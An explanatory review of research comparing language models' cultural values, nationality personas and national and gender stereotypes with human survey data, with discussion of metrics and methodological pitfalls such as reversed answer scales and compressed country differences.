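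A better study would put the same questions to many models from each country in one language, keep all the answers, and report both gaps. Until one exists, Haslett and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they tested more models and compared them directly with people. The developer's country probably has a small effect.

In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) also found that BLOOM and Qwen were less close to WEIRD countries' values than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3. The same two models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights principles, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

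This fits the pattern among people in countries nearer the survival end of the map. With only five models, it is no more than a hint that values and biases vary together across models. It also concerns only beliefs about men's authority, so it doesn't show whether the same models hold weaker stereotypes about girls and maths, as people in less individualist countries tend to.

### One set of answers for thirty countries

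*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) tests the most recent models in any of these comparisons: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5. It counts them as ten models because Mistral Medium 3.5 was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. The paper compares the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, using the European Social Survey instead of the more familiar World Values Survey, whose results models may have memorised.

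For each person and question, they calculated an alignment score:

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 3 and a model answers 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, the score on that question is 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. Averaging over the questions that all the models answered gives one score for each person-model pair.

Overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares people's values. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest averages, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. An answer of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 scores at least 0.55 with anyone, while an answer of 10 can score as low as 0.09.

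Swedes had the highest average alignment and Bulgarians the lowest, a gap of 0.09. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and richer and better-educated people also scored higher. The tilt Qi and colleagues found between countries therefore also appears within Europe and between social classes.

Wightman and colleagues then asked how well a person's country predicts their alignment score. Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) to 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). Fifteen personal characteristics, including age, education, income and religion, together explained no more than country did. Reweighting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people barely reduced the differences between countries.

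The result depends on what counts as a value. The full set of questions covered subjects that national politics strongly influences, such as gay rights, climate change and the European Union. On the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less for most of the models.

Each model's answers were the same whether Wightman and colleagues compared them with a Swede's or a Bulgarian's, so all the variation in these percentages came from the people. The percentages therefore don't measure how well a model distinguishes countries. Neither does the correlation of −0.70 that Atari and colleagues found, because any fixed set of answers close to American ones will fit other nations less well the further they are culturally from the United States.

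A model's answers can be close to those of one cultural zone without tracking how values differ between nations. A program that copied the average Swede's answers would produce the same pattern without containing any information about Bulgaria.

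## What models say when told to answer as a person from a given country

A nationality persona is an instruction to answer as a person from a named country. Researchers give a model an instruction such as "Answer as if you are from Egypt", followed by a survey question. They repeat this for other countries and compare the model's answers with real survey results from each country. Unlike default answers, persona answers can show whether the model reproduces the differences between countries found in the surveys.

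Some researchers describe a sample of people to the model, one at a time, giving each person's age, education and income as well as their country. They call this silicon sampling and hope it can replace some expensive surveys.

When Tao and colleagues told models to answer as a person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's values in most cases. A model may have learned how Egyptians answer surveys, or it may have learned what people write about Egyptians. Either would make its answers more religious when it responds as an Egyptian than when it responds as a Swede.

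### Beliefs about national character

People's beliefs about the typical member of their nation can be quite different from the personalities measured there. *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. It compared these ratings with personality tests that people in the same cultures had filled in about themselves or about someone they knew well.

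Two raters from the same culture agreed only a little, with a typical correlation of 0.17. But each culture had about 81 raters, and averaging removes most individual disagreement. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters whose ratings correlate at r is:

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With k = 81 and r = 0.17, this gives 13.77 / 14.6 = 0.94, which matches the typical figure Terracciano and colleagues report. Another 81 students would therefore have described nearly the same national character.

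The description was still wrong. The typical correlation between believed and measured national character was 0.04 across the traits. People also exaggerated the differences between cultures. They rated the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. When people rated individuals they knew, the largest gap in conscientiousness between any two cultures was 8 points.

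*Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (2023) describes a similar case. Canadians and Americans describe their national characters in nearly opposite terms, but when they rate someone they know well from their own country, the two countries' average profiles don't differ.

Personality tests may miss some real differences between countries, because people judge themselves and their friends against those around them. A punctual Swiss woman surrounded by punctual people may call herself average. This is less of a problem for questions about opinions, such as whether abortion is ever justifiable.

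Stereotypes can also be partly right. Terracciano and colleagues note that women score somewhat higher on tests of warmth and men on tests of assertiveness, as gender stereotypes suggest. So a model's description of a country may be accurate even if it is a stereotype.

A language model could easily pick up beliefs about national character. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (2018) links stereotypes of Canadians and Americans to the words people in the two countries use on Twitter. If several models describe Egyptians in the same way, or one model does so a hundred times, that is evidence of reliability, like the agreement between two groups of 81 students, but not evidence that the description is true.

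### Order, gaps and spread

Three comparisons with survey data help to separate knowledge of a population from a stereotype:

- **Order:** whether countries that score higher in the survey also score higher in the model's answers.
- **Gaps:** whether the countries' averages are as far apart as in the survey. Dividing the standard deviation of the model's country averages by that of the real ones gives 1 if the gaps are the right size overall.
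- **Spread:** whether the model's answers for different people in one country vary as much as real people's answers do.

Suppose people in three countries average 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point question, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each country. A model that gives averages of 2, 5 and 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each country, ranks the countries correctly. But its gaps between countries are three times as large as the real ones, and its spread within each country is a fifth of the real spread. This makes a weak national tendency look like a view that nearly everyone in the country shares.

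Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model's simulated Poles could disagree as much as real Poles do even if the model hasn't learned which Poles disagree. If it has learned about the population, its religious and secular Poles should also differ in the way real ones do.

A model that fails these checks can't stand in for a country's people, but passing them all would not prove that it understands the country, since it might have memorised published survey results.

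### The country name and the rest of the profile

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested all three against the European Social Survey. The models were Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, both small and about two years old. Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, described each one in English using up to 20 facts, and had the models answer 42 of the survey's questions as that person.

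For each question, Wang correlated the model's 30 country averages with the real ones. The table shows the median correlation over the 42 questions for Qwen, the better of the two models. For comparison, it also shows two predictions made without a language model.

| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
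| Country alone | 0.52 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
| Average of other countries in the region, no model | 0.55 |
| Region and national income, no model | 0.62 |

Giving Qwen only the country name worked as well as any profile in the table, and adding facts about people's education, work and income made the results slightly worse. If Qwen had learned how income and education relate to opinions in each country, these facts should have helped.

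The full profile without a country still gave 0.34, partly because it contains clues to the country. A simple program could guess the country from such a profile 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, because countries differ in their mixes of schooling, work and marriage.

Wang also gave the respondents a wrong nationality and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On the questions where Qwen did not confuse the direction of the scale, the median correlation with the person's real country was 0.56 when the prompt named the right country, 0.40 when it named none and 0.34 when it named a wrong one. But the answers hardly moved towards the wrong country. If the country's name alone determined the answers, a Norwegian labelled Portuguese should have answered like the Portuguese. So the name has most of the influence when the profile is short, and less when the profile includes many other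 details.

The differences between countries were far too small. The standard deviation of Qwen's country averages was 0.28 times the real figure, whereas people's beliefs about national character exaggerate the differences. Within countries, the spread was about 0.6 times the real one, and 95% of it was random variation that changed when Wang ran the same prompts again.

Qwen also failed to predict who holds which opinion. Within a country, the correlation between a person's real answers and the model's answers for that person was typically below 0.03. A simple statistical model that used five facts about each person, such as age and education, reached 0.21.

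Wang concludes that the name activates a "country-level assumption", a single expectation about a country that personal details don't change. Wang acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether that expectation came from survey results or from stereotypes.

A model that tracks national differences should predict a country's answers better than the average of its neighbours does. Qwen at best ranked countries about as well as the neighbours' average did, and its estimates of countries' average answers were much worse. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, Qwen's typical error was 0.180 with the full profile, compared with 0.056 for the neighbours' average, which was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Wang notes a similar result in *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), where ordinary statistical models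 predicted people's answers about life satisfaction in 64 countries better than four language models did.

Such rules need survey data from other countries, so a model might still help where no such data exist. Larger, newer models may also do better than Qwen 2.5-7B.

### Countries ranked backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen's answers ranked the countries more or less backwards. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Taken at face value, Qwen's answers to that question would make the most accepting countries in Europe seem the least accepting.

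The answer format caused most of the reversals. People who take this survey see a card on which 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, but Qwen's prompt gave only "Scale: 1-5". If Qwen treated a higher number as more agreement, it would have given the highest numbers to the countries it portrayed as most accepting, and the survey counts those numbers as rejection. On ten of the 11 reversed questions, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about.

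Wang tested this explanation by labeling the two ends of the scale in words, using the same respondents and 22 of the same questions. The tendency to reverse countries on these scales almost disappeared, and the median correlation across the 22 questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same effect.

A correlation of −0.82 contains as much information about countries as one of 0.82. Qwen put the countries in roughly the right order but reversed the answer scale. Averaging the correlations over all the questions would have hidden this, because the negative ones partly cancel out the positive ones.

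A single correlation across all questions and countries obscures this even more. That correlation was 0.82, mainly because some questions use a scale from 0 to 10 and others a scale from 1 to 4. A model that gave every country the same answers could also score highly, just by using larger numbers on the longer scales.

The problem could affect comparisons with the Inglehart–Welzel map too. The map's questions about happiness and national pride use 1 to mean very happy or very proud. If the prompt doesn't explain this, the model's answers could put the proudest nations at the wrong end of the scale.

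### Role-play and forecasts in newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four larger models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, using a language in which people in each country had taken the survey. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from the country, and another asked how it thought someone from the country would answer.

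They measured how far each answer was from the whole range of people's answers. If 70% of a country says yes to a question, the answer "yes" has a distance of 0.3 and "no" has a distance of 0.7. The researchers then calculated:

gain = distance of the model's default English answer − distance of its answer for the country

In the example, changing the answer from "no" to "yes" produces a gain of 0.4. The distance can't fall below 0.3, because the model gives one answer while people's answers differ. Small gains in the table therefore don't mean the remaining distance is all error.

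| Model | Distance of default answers | Gain from role-play | Gain from forecasting | Forecasts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

Asking for a forecast worked better than role-play for three of the four models, and for GPT-5.4 it worked better for all 13 countries. So a poor result from a nationality persona doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks information about the country. The persona's answer may mix what the model associates with people from the country and what it would say by default. Every prompt also ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure, which may have encouraged this mixing.

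Wang found no such difference. Qwen 2.5-7B had a median correlation of 0.44 whether it answered as the person or predicted what the person would say. Asking for a prediction may help less with smaller models because they contain less information to draw on, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

The gains were largest for countries whose values are far from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were small or negative for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, whose values were closer to the default answers. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, well-known contrasts more easily than fine distinctions between similar countries.

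The clearest success was on religion, where GPT-5.4 roughly reproduced the real order of countries, with the Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. It was less accurate on gender equality, where it overstated how egalitarian Argentines and Canadians are relative to the world average and understated how egalitarian the British are.

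The models did worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4's answers for India showed much more trust than Indians report, and its answers for China did not show the very high trust that people there report. In Wang's study, however, trust in the police, parliament and the courts was among the topics where Qwen 2.5-7B did best, with correlations near 0.8.

The choice of countries may explain this. In Europe, trust in institutions tends to be higher in richer and better-governed countries, so a model could rank them well from general knowledge of living conditions, but China doesn't follow that pattern. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people say publicly about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves, which fits both results.

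Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models trained for particular regions, one Hindi (Airavata), one Russian (YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B) and one Arabic (Jais-2-8B-Chat). None forecast its own region's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. For the three Arab countries, Jais's forecasts were slightly further from people's answers than its default answers were, a loss of 0.022, while GPT-5.4's forecasts were closer than its defaults, a gain of 0.114. The regional models are much smaller than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of regional training.

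### Personas with values instead of a nationality

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B a set of values and let it choose a plausible country, instead of assigning one. They had it write a short biography for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of ten characteristics, including religiosity, national pride, trust and attitudes to outsiders. The model then answered the ten map questions as each of these people.

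The personas spread over a far larger area of the Inglehart–Welzel map than countries do. Without a persona, the model's answers placed it in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. The personas of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B were also widely spread.

The spread shows that models can express values far from their defaults when a prompt specifies them, but not that they have learned how values vary within a country. Greco and colleagues gave every combination equal weight, including combinations that hardly exist among real people. The results are also partly circular, since a persona described as happy and trusting will naturally say it is happy and trusts people. The model placed these personas mostly in North America and Europe, and most often in the United States.

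A model told to answer as someone with particular values can produce a caricature. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, told GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to answer as someone who strongly favours individualism or collectivism. The models' rejection of the opposite values grew about three times as much as their support for the assigned ones. Some exaggeration was to be expected, because the prompt described someone who attached "extremely more importance" to one side. But many people value both independence and close family ties, and a model that treats the two as opposites will misrepresent them.

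### How personas rate other nations

The experiments described so far concern values. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) tested a social bias in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-27B answer as people of 193 nationalities, gave each persona a description such as "friendly" or "greedy", and asked which nation came to mind.

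The table shows the percentage of each region's mentions that were in response to a positive description, averaged over all personas. There were equal numbers of positive and negative descriptions, so 50% is neutral.

| Region of the nation mentioned | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 63% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Asia-Pacific | 55% | 46% | 54% | 63% |
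| Africa | 53% | 38% | 52% | 36% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 53% | 39% | 50% | 41% |
| Eastern Europe | 44% | 33% | 33% | 30% |

The regions are United Nations groups, and the "others" in "Western European and Others" include the United States, Canada and Australia. All four models rated this group above Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa, although Gemma2 rated it only one point above Africa. The low rating of Eastern Europe was the most consistent result.

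Assigning a nationality had more effect on which countries the models mentioned than on which ones they favoured. Personas often named their own country or its neighbours. In the four cases that Kamruzzaman and Kim examined closely, the persona also favoured its own country and associated a rival with negative descriptions. The rival was Russia for the American persona, Ukraine for the Russian one and Pakistan for the Indian one.

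Some of the personas were then compared with real opinion polls. When Gemma2 answered as an American, it was favourable to Canada, Britain, Mexico, India, Japan and France 100% of the time and to Russia, Iran, Iraq and North Korea 0% of the time. Real Americans' favourable ratings ranged from 59% for Mexico to 88% for Canada in the first group, and from 9% to 17% in the second. The rank correlation was 0.855, even though Gemma2 had only sorted the countries into friends and enemies. The persona therefore matched the order of Americans' ratings well, but it poorly reproduced the gaps between the ratings and their spread.

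In the opposite direction, personas from ten countries rated the United States. Nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were favourable, including those of its Hungarian persona, although only 44% of real Hungarians viewed the country favourably. Its rank correlation with the polls was about −0.06, but this figure means very little because nine of the ten personas tied at 100% and the British one scored 99.67%.

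The Canadian persona's view of the United States also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Averaged over the four models, it was favourable 99.9% of the time when asked directly. But when it named the United States in response to a description, that description was positive only 32% of the time. Khan and colleagues similarly found that national preferences depended on whether they included a neutral option.

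### Overstating the moral concern of Western societies

Models also misjudge how much people in different countries care about morality. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (PNAS, March 2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

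According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, researchers compared language models' estimates of moral concern in different countries with the answers of 90,802 people. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. The GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in those such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

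This looks like a flattering stereotype of the West, but a model that understates the differences between countries could make the same errors. Suppose Nigerians average 4.2 out of 5 on moral concern and Canadians 3.4, and a model puts both at 3.8. It overestimates Canadians and underestimates Nigerians by 0.4 each, without distinguishing between them. Wang's results show that models can understate such differences severely.

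Compression can't easily explain all of the errors, because they depended on the value as well as the country. Dolan reports that the models underestimated equality and purity in most countries and overestimated care and authority in Western ones. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) used an older questionnaire on moral values in 19 cultural contexts and found that models also failed to represent the diversity of people's moral views.

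Differences in answering style could also contribute. The questionnaire asks how far people accept moral statements, and people in some countries agree with statements more readily than people in others. That would raise their scores on all six values, so a model that correctly estimated their real concern would seem to underestimate it.

Zewail's team ruled out some other explanations, according to Dolan. The underestimates for non-Western countries remained when the team questioned models and people in local languages, with 4,666 new participants in nine countries. The team also found a similar pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Neither check tests for compression, though. Testing whether the models rank the 48 countries correctly on each value, and how large they make the gaps, would show how much of the error comes from stereotypes of particular nations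 and how much from a failure to tell nations apart.

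## How prompt language changes stereotypes and values

Unlike a nationality persona, the language of a prompt doesn't specify whom a model should imitate. A model that receives a request in Korean could give the same answer as it would in English, only written in Korean. If the answer changes, either the model has learned to associate something different with Korean, or the translation has changed the request.

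Changing the prompt language is also closer to ordinary use. People in Seoul seldom tell a chatbot that they are Korean, but many write to it in Korean. As with word embeddings, though, several countries can share a language.

### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of stereotypes across languages. It covers 23 models from ten companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

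The researchers asked the models for short stories without mentioning stereotypes. Each prompt specified one of 79 facts about the main character, such as an age group or a religion, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Each model therefore wrote 2,844 stories in each language. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Three language models then read every story and recorded 19 characteristics of the main character, including gender, job and income.

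An association counted if it passed a statistical test and at least doubled the usual frequency of a trait. The researchers call this ratio the lift:

lift = share of characters with trait B among those with trait A / share with trait B among all characters

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3.

This produced 1,580 different associations, most of them harmless, such as old people being retired. To find the harmful ones, the researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. About eight people rated each association from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, and those with a median rating of 4 or more counted as harmful. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

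Le Jeune and colleagues then compared the languages. They dropped the lift rule here because a Hindi prompt fills the stories with South Asian characters, which changes the usual frequency of many traits. Instead, they counted an association only if its effect was at least medium-sized and at least two models produced it. When a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two of the ten languages about half the time.

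That fraction is probably too high. Each model wrote only 36 stories per fact in each language, so the test must have missed many weak associations. Suppose a stereotype is equally strong in all ten languages but has only a 15% chance of being detected in each. If it is detected at all, there is a 78% chance that it will be detected in only one or two languages and wrongly appear local.

Pooling the models reduces this problem, because chance misses would fall in different languages for different models. Le Jeune and colleagues calculated an effective number of languages for each association, which is 1 if every case is in one language and 10 if the cases are spread evenly across all ten. It was below 2 for 22% of associations and at least 9 for 15%. These figures include harmless associations, but they suggest that some stereotypes really are local while others appear in almost all of the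 languages.

### Which groups the stories stereotype

The local stereotypes often concerned groups prominent where people speak the language. English stories portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. Stories in several Western European languages shared a stereotype about immigration. Models linked rural people with illiteracy almost only in languages tied to developing countries. In all ten languages, however, they linked administrative jobs with women and poverty with disability.

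For each language, the researchers listed majority and protected minority identities. They compared how many harmful associations each group received in that language and in the others. Majority groups generally received fewer in their own language than in other languages, while the minority groups listed for that language received more.

Christians were an exception, attracting more harmful associations in the seven languages where they are the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English the word "Christian" tends to produce a working-class Latin American character, who then attracts stereotypes about that group. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and almost any failed prediction could be explained away in a similar manner.

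The characters' origins show what kind of society each language brought to mind.

| Prompt language | Most common region of origin | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin America (37%) | North America (33%) |
| French | Europe (31%) | North Africa (24%) |
| Italian | Europe (59%) | Latin America (11%) |
| Dutch | Europe (47%) | North Africa (15%) |
| Spanish | Latin America (67%) | Europe (9%) |
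| Portuguese | Latin America (80%) | South Asia (3%) |
| Ukrainian | Europe (78%) | Latin America (4%) |
| Arabic | Middle East (48%) | North Africa (25%) |
| Hindi | South Asia (84%) | North America (3%) |
| Chinese | East Asia (47%) | North America (17%) |

Some languages also had more harmful associations in common than others. French, Italian and Dutch grouped together in 81% of 1,000 analyses, each run on a random resample of the associations. No other set of three languages did so in more than 24%. Spanish and Portuguese paired less often, in 41%.

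The stronger block includes languages from both Catholic and Protestant Europe, since the map places France and Italy in the first group and the Netherlands in the second. Immigration seems a better explanation than church history, at least for French and Dutch, where North Africa was the second most common origin. Spanish and Portuguese stories were both set mostly among Latin Americans.

The raters may have helped to create the Western European block, because the blocks depend only on associations that they considered harmful. All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, and about 90% were white. They would readily recognise a stereotype about immigrants in Western Europe, but could miss one that mainly offends people in India or Ukraine.

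The lead authors work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and benefits from their conclusion that testing in only one language underestimates harm. They have published the stories and ratings, so researchers can ask people in other countries to rate the same associations.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody measured whether Dutch or Hindi speakers hold the stereotypes found in the Dutch or Hindi stories. The study shows that models' stereotypes vary by language, but not that the stereotypes in each language match those of its speakers.

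### Gender gaps in four languages

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, China's DeepSeek (deepseek-reasoner), Korea's HyperCLOVA X, and Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company built for the Japanese market.

Each prompt asked the model to act as a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". It gave only the candidate's sex, then asked the model to rate the candidate on 100 statements from a standard personality questionnaire. Each model rated a man 400 times and a woman 400 times in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

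The analysis focuses on emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The measure of the gender gap is Cohen's d:

d = (average for women − average for men) / average of the two standard deviations

For comparison, Choi and colleagues used the self-ratings of 347,192 people in 48 countries. The table compares each language with one population, using Hong Kong in place of mainland China because the human data do not cover the mainland.

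| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (United States, Korea, Japan, Hong Kong) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

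Among people, the gap ranges from 0.41 in Korea to 1.19 in Argentina, a span of 0.78. The models' gaps span 1.98, about 2.5 times as much. Claude's gap when prompted in Korean is five times the gap Koreans report.

Most of this spread comes from the choice of model, not the language. The gap ranges from 0.12 for HyperCLOVA X to 1.69 for Claude when averaged over the four languages, but only from 0.71 in Korean to 0.84 in Japanese when averaged over the six models.

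The models' order of the four languages also doesn't generally match people's. Gemini's order matches exactly, but Claude's is the exact reverse, and the average rank correlation for the six models is about −0.1. Four languages have only 24 possible orders, so at least one of six models would match perfectly by chance about 23% of the time.

Among the American models, only Claude's gender gap grew outside English, and it barely grew in Chinese. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and Gemini shrank in all three other languages. Choi and colleagues describe the American models' results as an amplification of stereotypes outside English, but the gaps for GPT-5.2 and Gemini grew only relative to the local population's, mainly because East Asians report smaller gender gaps than Americans do.

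The comparison with people has a serious weakness, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The people described themselves, while the models described a stranger based on only one fact. A Korean manager told only the candidate's sex might also exaggerate, as people do when they describe national character. A fairer test would give Korean managers the same prompt.

Cohen's d can also make a small difference look large. The standard deviation for people reflects how much individuals differ, but a model's reflects how much its answers vary when researchers repeat a prompt. If a model rated women 0.4 points higher and its answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, d would be 2. Among people with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same difference would give a d of 0.67. Choi and colleagues found the same broad pattern with other formulas, but the gaps in points would be easier to interpret.

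Some Asian models may also show near-zero gaps because they misapplied the answer scale. Choi and colleagues changed the meaning of the numbers from run to run, so 5 might mean strong agreement in one run and something else in the next. A model that didn't adjust to these changes would give women and men similar averages, whatever it associated with them. Qwen 2.5-7B had trouble with reversed scales in Wang's study of European personas.

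Syn-Pro's gap in Japanese was 0.54, near the 0.47 that Japanese people report, but this close match hid errors that partly cancelled out. Its gap in sentimentality was too large (0.63 instead of 0.39), and its gap in anxiety had the wrong sign (−0.04 instead of 0.14).

### A shared European core

Other tests find much the same gender stereotypes in every language. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in 30 European languages. The models came from six families: EuroLLM, Salamandra, Teuken, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Llama 3. None had more than 14 billion parameters, so they are much smaller than the models behind the main chatbots.

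The models wrote nothing in this test. Rowe and colleagues took sentences such as "I am emotional" and calculated whether each model found the masculine or the feminine version more probable. In a language that marks gender on the adjective, the two versions differ in a letter or two. In English, the sentence ends with "he said" or "she said". Because models favour masculine forms in general, the researchers compared two averages:

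stereotype rate = average preference for the masculine in sentences about male stereotypes / average preference for the masculine in sentences about female stereotypes

If the averages are 0.60 and 0.50, the rate is 1.2. A rate of 1 means no stereotyping.

Of the 16 stereotypes, 13 appeared consistently across the models and languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. There were a few local exceptions. For example, models prompted in Slovenian firmly linked weakness with women, while in most languages they did not.

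A model can express some of the same stereotypes in every language and still match the stereotypes people hold. Most people in every nation that Nater's team studied stereotype men as agentic and women as communal, so a model that varied a lot on this point would be wrong.

The method used by Rowe and colleagues also favours finding similar stereotypes across languages, because they translated one list of English sentences into 29 languages. That list can show whether familiar stereotypes are present but can't reveal one that exists only in Hungary. *StereoTales* drew its associations from the stories, so it could find both familiar and local stereotypes.

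*EuroGEST* also found higher stereotype rates in larger models and in the languages that a model officially supports, which complicates comparisons across languages. Weak stereotypes in Irish or Maltese may mean only that the model handles the language poorly, much as bad translation may have lowered some of Napp's scores.

### Posts written by local people

To avoid translated sentences, *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Only the search terms were translated. Posts stayed in the dataset only if three native speakers agreed on what kind of stereotype about gender, race or religion they contained.

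Six models, all old by now, chose between a stereotypical version of each post and one with the opposite group. They were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model made the choice ten times. If it picked the stereotypical version X times, the score was:

B = 2 · |X − 5| / 10

The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if all ten choices are the same. It doesn't show the direction, so a model that rejected the stereotype ten times would also score 1. Flipping a coin ten times would give an average of 0.246.

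Scores averaged 0.250 in English, 0.284 in French, 0.315 in Spanish and 0.319 in German. The English average is almost exactly what coin flips would produce, and GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini scored below that level in nearly every language. These results are therefore poor evidence that models are more prejudiced in German than in English.

Scores also differed between countries that share a language. Posts from Australian forums scored 0.279 and posts from Canadian ones 0.220. That gap of 0.059 is nearly as large as the one between English and Spanish, although Australia and Canada are in the same cultural zone. Mexico and Spain are in different zones, but the gap between them was only 0.028. One score per language can therefore hide differences nearly as large as those between languages. Sun warns that the forums differ in topic and wording as well as country, so the scores are not a ranking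 of nations.

The task matters as much as the prompt language. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Its stereotype score is how often a model gave a character the expected gender for the job, minus how often it gave the unexpected one. In English, the score was 0.5 to 0.8 when models filled in a missing word, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news reports. In Chinese, it was between 0.2 and 0.7 on all three tasks. The models' output was therefore much less stereotyped in English than in Chinese for news reports, but not for filling in a word.

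*Cross-linguistic Social Bias in LLMs* (Baskara, 2025), a small study written as a bachelor's thesis, compared the biases of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mini in different languages with Hofstede's scores for masculinity, a dimension of cultural values. Masculinity alone did not explain the differences in bias between languages.

### Language against a named culture

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared how changing the prompt language, naming a culture, and doing both affect the values that models express. The study used 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, in 11 languages. The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model.

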